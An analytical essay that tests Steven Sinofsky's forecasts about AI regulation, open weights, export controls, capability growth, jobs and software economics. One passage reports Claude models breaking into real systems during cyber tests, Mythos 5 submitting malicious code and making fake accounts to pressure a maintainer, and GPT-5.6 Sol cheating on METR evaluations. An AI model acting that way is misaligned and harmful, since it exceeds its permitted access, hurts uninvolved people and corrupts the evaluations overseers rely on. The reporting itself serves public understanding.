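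Sinofsky was right that computing power is a crude measure and that the leading companies would keep going. He expected the computing threshold to become obsolete, but it was still in use three years later. He also guessed that companies testifying before Congress had chosen the threshold to suit themselves, but this is unconfirmed.

### Open-weight models and distillation

Sinofsky feared that officials would use the order's definition of dangerous models against open-source developers, who would have to defend their work in court as free speech. The 2023 order does not seem to have led to any such case. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of advanced models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025.

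Pressure on open-weight developers grew in 2026, but mostly on Chinese ones and for a different reason. Sokhansanj writes that in April the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities to distill American models, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on the subject. Sokhansanj also asks how much distillation contributes to the threat. An interagency panel then approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies need a license to supply. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off on listing them to avoid friction with Beijing.

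In July the administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi, a cheap model that American businesses were adopting. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios, who said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation but that covert distillation on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". In the same week, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind other frontier models in cyber capabilities. The case against Moonshot therefore rested mainly on theft, whereas the 2023 order concerned what people might do with a powerful model after its release.

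The title of post 241, "Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is", suggests that Sinofsky and Kratsios agreed about ordinary distillation. They disagreed about whether the government should do anything about the weaponized kind. Events since then give some support to each. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. If so, the companies could do a good deal to limit it without a new law. But Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad, which a Commerce Department rule of November 19 restricts. Government intervention may be unwise, as Sinofsky argues, but this evidence suggests it could slow Chinese developers considerably.

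Congress has so far put more effort into competing with Chinese open-weight models than into banning open weights. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and their first set of recommendations was to "Build the American Alternative". The report's foreword is more ominous, comparing the models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which cost taxpayers billions of dollars to remove.

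A ban on publishing weights would face trouble in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Sinofsky's free-speech question was still open in October, when Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wrote that it was unclear whether weights are speech but recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

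The forecasts about regulation had mixed results. Developers of open-weight models did face legal threats, but for copying rather than publishing, and the administration that made the threats generally defended open models. No federal ban on releasing weights appears to have taken effect.

### From encryption to export controls

In the 1990s, American companies needed a license to export software with strong encryption, and some sold a weaker version abroad. Sinofsky thought the 2023 order's language about weapons and cyberattacks was "precisely the kind" officials had used then.

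On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because a public service cannot easily check its customers' nationality, and restored them on July 1. This claim came true more literally than the other four. The legal tool was much the same as the one used for encryption, though the encryption controls lasted for years and this ban lasted nineteen days.

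It did so under the president who had revoked the 2023 order. Trump's June 2 order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", which resembles the language of post 211, and section 3(c) says that nothing in the order's voluntary review authorizes mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) complained on June 5, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the framework lacked force. A week later, the government acted forcefully outside the framework by using export controls.

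OpenAI came next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and sharing their names with officials. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, called the system "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of the limited release. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in August. Sacks had reportedly warned Trump of this danger in May.

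It is not quite a license, because no statute requires one and OpenAI agreed to a request. The Center for American Progress also acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate on security grounds. Still, a company is unlikely to refuse such a request just after seeing a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days.

Companies also cannot look up the rules, whereas the 2023 order and its thresholds were public. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's analysis, was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers.

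This outcome is awkward for a16z. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July 2024, the same month as the Little Tech Agenda, although Horowitz later said he would also donate to Kamala Harris's campaign. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the technology industry had also "bet heavily" on Trump and his early hands-off approach, but by late June some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

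Sinofsky was right about how officials might behave but wrong about what would enable them. His essay treated the 2023 order as the danger, but that order was revoked almost seventeen months before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. The department used export-control powers it already had. Sinofsky prefers existing law to new AI rules, but here existing law was enough to take two models off the market.

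### Regulation in the states

Regulation also extended to the federal level. In his preemption order of December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on January 1. *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, an alert from the law firm Lathrop GPM, explains how the June 2026 order builds on the preemption order. The federal government was thus trying to remove state rules while creating a review of its own. In June, Axios described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

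### Did the 2023 order stifle innovation?

The main charge in post 211, that the order would slow AI's progress, is missing from the table because it is so hard to test. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Its best-known requirement applied above a threshold that no publicly known model crossed in that time, and its two main rules were never finished. AI advanced quickly while the order was in force, but nobody knows how quickly it would have advanced otherwise. Some investors may have stayed away because they feared stricter rules later, and there would be no evidence of companies that never started as a result.

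One possible sign of harm would have been developers keeping their training runs just under 10^26 operations to avoid the paperwork. Llama 3.1 was far below that threshold and Grok 3 was far above it. This is mild evidence, from only two models, that developers chose the size of their runs for other reasons.

The policies of 2026 should be easier to judge. Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales of its best models, and OpenAI waited twelve days for approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so researchers could look for companies that slow down or restructure as they approach that figure.

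## Which of its forecasts about the technology and the industry held up?

Post 211 was mainly about government, but its argument also depended on how fast AI was improving, what harm it had done so far and whose work it would replace. Sinofsky later added forecasts about the price of AI, the software business and computer security. The verdicts below use the same method as those on regulation and also date from early December 2026.

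| Date | Claim | What would have counted against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2023 | AI "is not advancing at the exponential rates we saw in microprocessors" | A measure of AI ability that doubles faster than every two years | Failed |
| Nov. 2023 | AI has no products in the market, and so no problems | Widely used products that cause trouble | Failed |
| Nov. 2023 | The order will hand the next platform to incumbents or, more likely, foreign newcomers | New American companies lead, or the order has little effect | Cause not shown |
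| Nov. 2023 | Fears that AI will soon eliminate office jobs are baseless | Office employment falls because of AI | Unresolved |
| Jan. 2025 | Core AI technology becomes a commodity | Customers keep paying much more for the best models | Mixed |
| Jan. 2025 | Customers will not accept costly usage-based pricing | It remains a normal way to sell AI | Failed so far |
| Feb. 2026 | AI leads to more software than ever, without a broad turnover of companies | Demand shrinks, or many leading companies fail within a few years | Too early |
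| Aug. 2026 | AI changes the speed and scale of security problems but not their nature | Attacks with no real precedent | Mixed |

### The pace of progress

In Hardcore Software's essay on the order, Sinofsky compared AI unfavorably with microprocessors, data storage and the number of computers on the internet after 1994. Under Moore's Law in its usual form, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so it grows about 2.8 times (2^(3/2)) in three years.

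The best-known measure of AI progress appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the Berkeley research nonprofit updates as it tests new models. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to AI agents and skilled people. It times the people, then fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(t)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. The "50% time horizon" is the t at which the curve predicts success half the time. The log-odds are zero there, so log(t) = a/b. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

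By October 2026, METR's figures implied that the horizon had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Three years at that rate would bring about 8.5 doublings, or about 360-fold growth. Even at the slowest rate in the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 104 to 158 days, the horizon would grow about 120-fold. A quantity that doubled every year, which is faster than chips improve, would grow only eightfold in the same period.

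Comparing individual models gives much the same result. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 3.6 minutes for the version of GPT-4 from November 2023, the month of Sinofsky's complaint, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 200-fold increase, whereas chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved by a factor of about 2.2 over the same period. Both time horizons are very uncertain, but dividing the bottom of the range for Opus (5.3 hours) by the top of the range for GPT-4 (7.5 minutes) still gives a factor of 42.

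Transistor counts and time horizons are not strictly comparable. Each transistor is worth about as much as the next, but a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. GPT-4 was near the start of that range in November 2023, so about three of the later doublings required little improvement in capability. Even without that range, the horizon grew 24-fold, from 30 minutes to 12 hours.

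Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale whose units are all the same size. If so, it makes little sense to say that AI is improving faster than chips, or more slowly, as Sinofsky claims.

The human times are another weak point. When METR enlarged its test in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

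Sinofsky's claim was already wrong by this measure when he made it, because METR's horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. He could not have known that, because METR did not publish its method until March 2025. Specialists have underestimated the pace too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by early March her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

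He was right, though, that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's capabilities, and the best one, METR's time horizon, is now becoming harder to use. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard setup. The model's estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

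The measure is also weak evidence about work that a computer cannot grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, included more tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sinofsky's comparison may therefore hold up better for judgment than for code, but he made it about AI in general.

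### Products and security problems

His claim that AI had "no in-market problems" was doubtful even in 2023 and is now out of date. More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

Some of the problems of 2026 sound like science fiction. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their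 surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026). METR investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The UK AI Security Institute had a worse case in July, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute reran the scenario and told the model its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The institute says no harm resulted.

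Sinofsky could object that these were tests, in the British case with cyber safeguards off, and not products on the market. That objection would be harder to make about the wave of hacking in October, which followed the discovery of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Häggström (2026), in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, blames the wave on the hacking abilities of the leading models and calls those days probably the worst ever for cybersecurity. He has warned about AI for years and wrote only two days after the news broke, so his judgment may not hold up, but critics of regulation can no longer say that there is nothing to regulate.

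Sinofsky published post 242, his essay on security, a month after Anthropic's first disclosure. Few would dispute the part of its claim about speed and scale. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthors had already described AI agents working "at machine speed and global scale" in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security.

It is less clear whether the nature of the problem has changed. Steve Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* contrasts the new models with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which defenders had a decade to absorb. Blank thinks the routines they developed then were right for "the wrong future", because Mythos has changed what people can do, not only what they know. Much of his argument is still about pace, and Sinofsky could accept it. The PHP attacks exploited flaws in ordinary software, and patching is still the remedy for such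 flaws.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, makes a stronger case for a change in kind. He separates people who hack with AI from AIs that hack on their own without malice, and calls the latter potentially the most destabilizing. Laws against hacking usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody did in Anthropic's four incidents. The worm that the graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 is a precedent for unintended damage, since it spread much further than he said he had intended. But the worm only copied itself by methods Morris had written, whereas Mythos 5 apparently came up with the fake accounts itself. Sinofsky's description fits the PHP attacks well but the British test rather badly.

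### Who leads

Sinofsky ended post 211 by warning that the order would turn the next platform over to American incumbents and "far more likely new companies in other countries". As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google is clearly an incumbent. OpenAI and Anthropic were young in 2023, but they were already prominent in AI and well known in Washington, so they count as incumbents in Sinofsky's account. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, is probably the most successful American newcomer, but Musk himself said in November that its coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK.

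Foreign newcomers have done best with open-weight models. The leading ones come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in 2023, and are some months behind the best American models. House investigators found that American businesses use these models widely. That is an impressive record for new companies, but Sinofsky had thought it more likely that the platform would change hands, and it has not.

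Neither result can be credited to the order, because its main rules never took effect and the same American companies stayed ahead after Trump revoked it. Cost alone would keep most startups out under any rules. Chinese developers are also limited by a shortage of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. A company without enough chips to serve customers worldwide has a good reason to let them run its models on their own computers.

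Sinofsky himself gave this sort of explanation fifteen months after the order, though he did not mention the order. In Hardcore Software's *228. DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, he wrote that China had more engineers than data centers and so was bound to find a different solution, which American companies failed to see because they were used to spending heavily.

### Jobs

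In post 211, Sinofsky also criticized the order for treating AI as a threat to workers. He recalled that people had expected the PC to put typists and bookkeepers out of work, but word processors and spreadsheets greatly increased the number of people doing such tasks. He added that Amazon's cashierless stores had gone back to having more staff. He called it "a baseless projection" to think that lawyers and marketing professionals would fare differently, at least for a while.

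By November 2026 the fear had some basis. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

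AI is only a possible cause. The figure of 1.5 million depends on extending a trend from before the pandemic, which disrupted hiring in many ways. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates would have cut back even without AI. The timing also weakens the AI explanation, because in the spring of 2023 the best model METR tested had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. Few employers could have replaced anyone with it, though some may have held off hiring because they expected something better. Comparing jobs within the same companies would give better evidence, since higher interest rates should affect hiring for all jobs, while AI should mainly affect hiring for work it does well.

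In February 2026 Sinofsky again used banking as his model, writing that more people work in more bank locations per capita than ever before. He gave no figures, and American banks have been closing branches for more than a decade.

### DeepSeek and the price of AI

The DeepSeek essay rests on a pattern Sinofsky sees throughout the history of computing. Rich companies "scale up" by building ever larger machines, until someone with less money "scales out" with many cheap ones. AT&T wanted to build the internet by enlarging its telephone network and dismissed the technology the internet came to use as a toy. Cisco adopted that technology and won. Sinofsky expected AI to go the same way, with the core technology becoming free or a commodity. Large companies would either bundle AI with products they already sold or give it away as open source, and anyone trying to sell it separately would struggle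 to compete with both.

Investors had a similar thought. DeepSeek's launch wiped $593 billion from Nvidia's market value in one day, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival*. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella was more optimistic. Fortune (2025) connected his view to the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource overall when they can use it more efficiently.

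AI of a given quality had been getting cheaper well before DeepSeek. In March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, a small model that users preferred to GPT-4 in blind comparisons. That was a 200-fold drop in price in sixteen months. Since then, Chinese companies have released open-weight models that anyone can run for the cost of the hardware. Customers willing to use a model some months behind the newest can now get the model itself free, which is close to what Sinofsky predicted.

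Spending on large machines has still grown, as Nadella expected. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centers, according to Xinhua (November 2026). Sinofsky said he was not predicting stock prices, but he did advise the industry to scale out rather than up. Nearly two years later, the industry is scaling up faster than ever.

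OpenAI's accounts give some support to each side. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, which fits Sinofsky's complaint that the big companies' approach was "consuming too much capital". But sellers of a commodity don't usually triple their revenue while free alternatives are a few months behind, so customers are evidently still willing to pay for the best models.

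His forecast about pricing has done worse. He wrote that the market "simply doesn't accept solutions that cost more, especially consumption-based pricing". But businesses had been renting cloud computing by the hour for almost twenty years. The same week, Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America's analysts expected Microsoft, like Salesforce, to charge customers for each use of its AI. DeepSeek, which the essay praises, sells access to its own models by the token. Sinofsky's claim fits ordinary office workers and consumers better, since they mostly pay a flat fee or nothing. He also noted that Microsoft and Google had already begun to reset their prices after about a year.

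He admitted that DeepSeek appealed to his "confirmation bias". He also wrote that if no new Cisco appeared, a big company "(or three)" might bundle AI for everyone, as happened with browsers. That makes the commodity forecast hard to refute, because it allows for either startups or incumbents to win.

### The death of software

In 2023 Sinofsky was "by no means certain" that AI was the next technology platform. He thought it might be a stage on the way to something else, or an ingredient that companies would add to existing products. This was sensible, and the second possibility still describes much of how people encounter AI at work. By February 2026 he was writing about AI as the next "platform of computing" and addressing the worry that it would leave no room for other software.

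Just after Microsoft lost $357 billion of market value in a single day, the second-largest such loss in history, Sinofsky responded with five forecasts. He expected that there would be more software than ever, AI would become part of more complex products, people would invent new tools, and expertise in particular fields would matter more. He also expected some companies to fail, but no broad turnover "on any investing timeline". He reasoned that the world was far from having all the software it could use.

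Some early evidence supports his forecast. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years, so hardly anyone commissioned such work. The need already existed, and lower costs are turning it into demand.

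More software doesn't guarantee more business for software companies, however. Suppose the amount of software people want depends on its price P as

Q ∝ P^(−ε)

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. Total spending is P × Q, or P^(1−ε). If AI cuts the price to a tenth and ε is 0.5, people use about 3.2 times as much software but spend 68% less on it. If ε is 1.5, they use about 32 times as much and spend 3.2 times more. "More software than ever" comes true in both cases. Only in the second does the industry grow, and even then the money may go to AI companies, or customers may write their own programs.

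Settling the matter would take several years of figures on what customers spend on software, whether they renew their contracts, and how many programs they use. A count of programs written would mostly measure how cheap they had become. The forecast about companies also needs a deadline, because Sinofsky never says how long an investing timeline is. Five years would be fair, so he will have been right about the companies if most of the largest software companies of February 2026 are still independent and growing in 2031.
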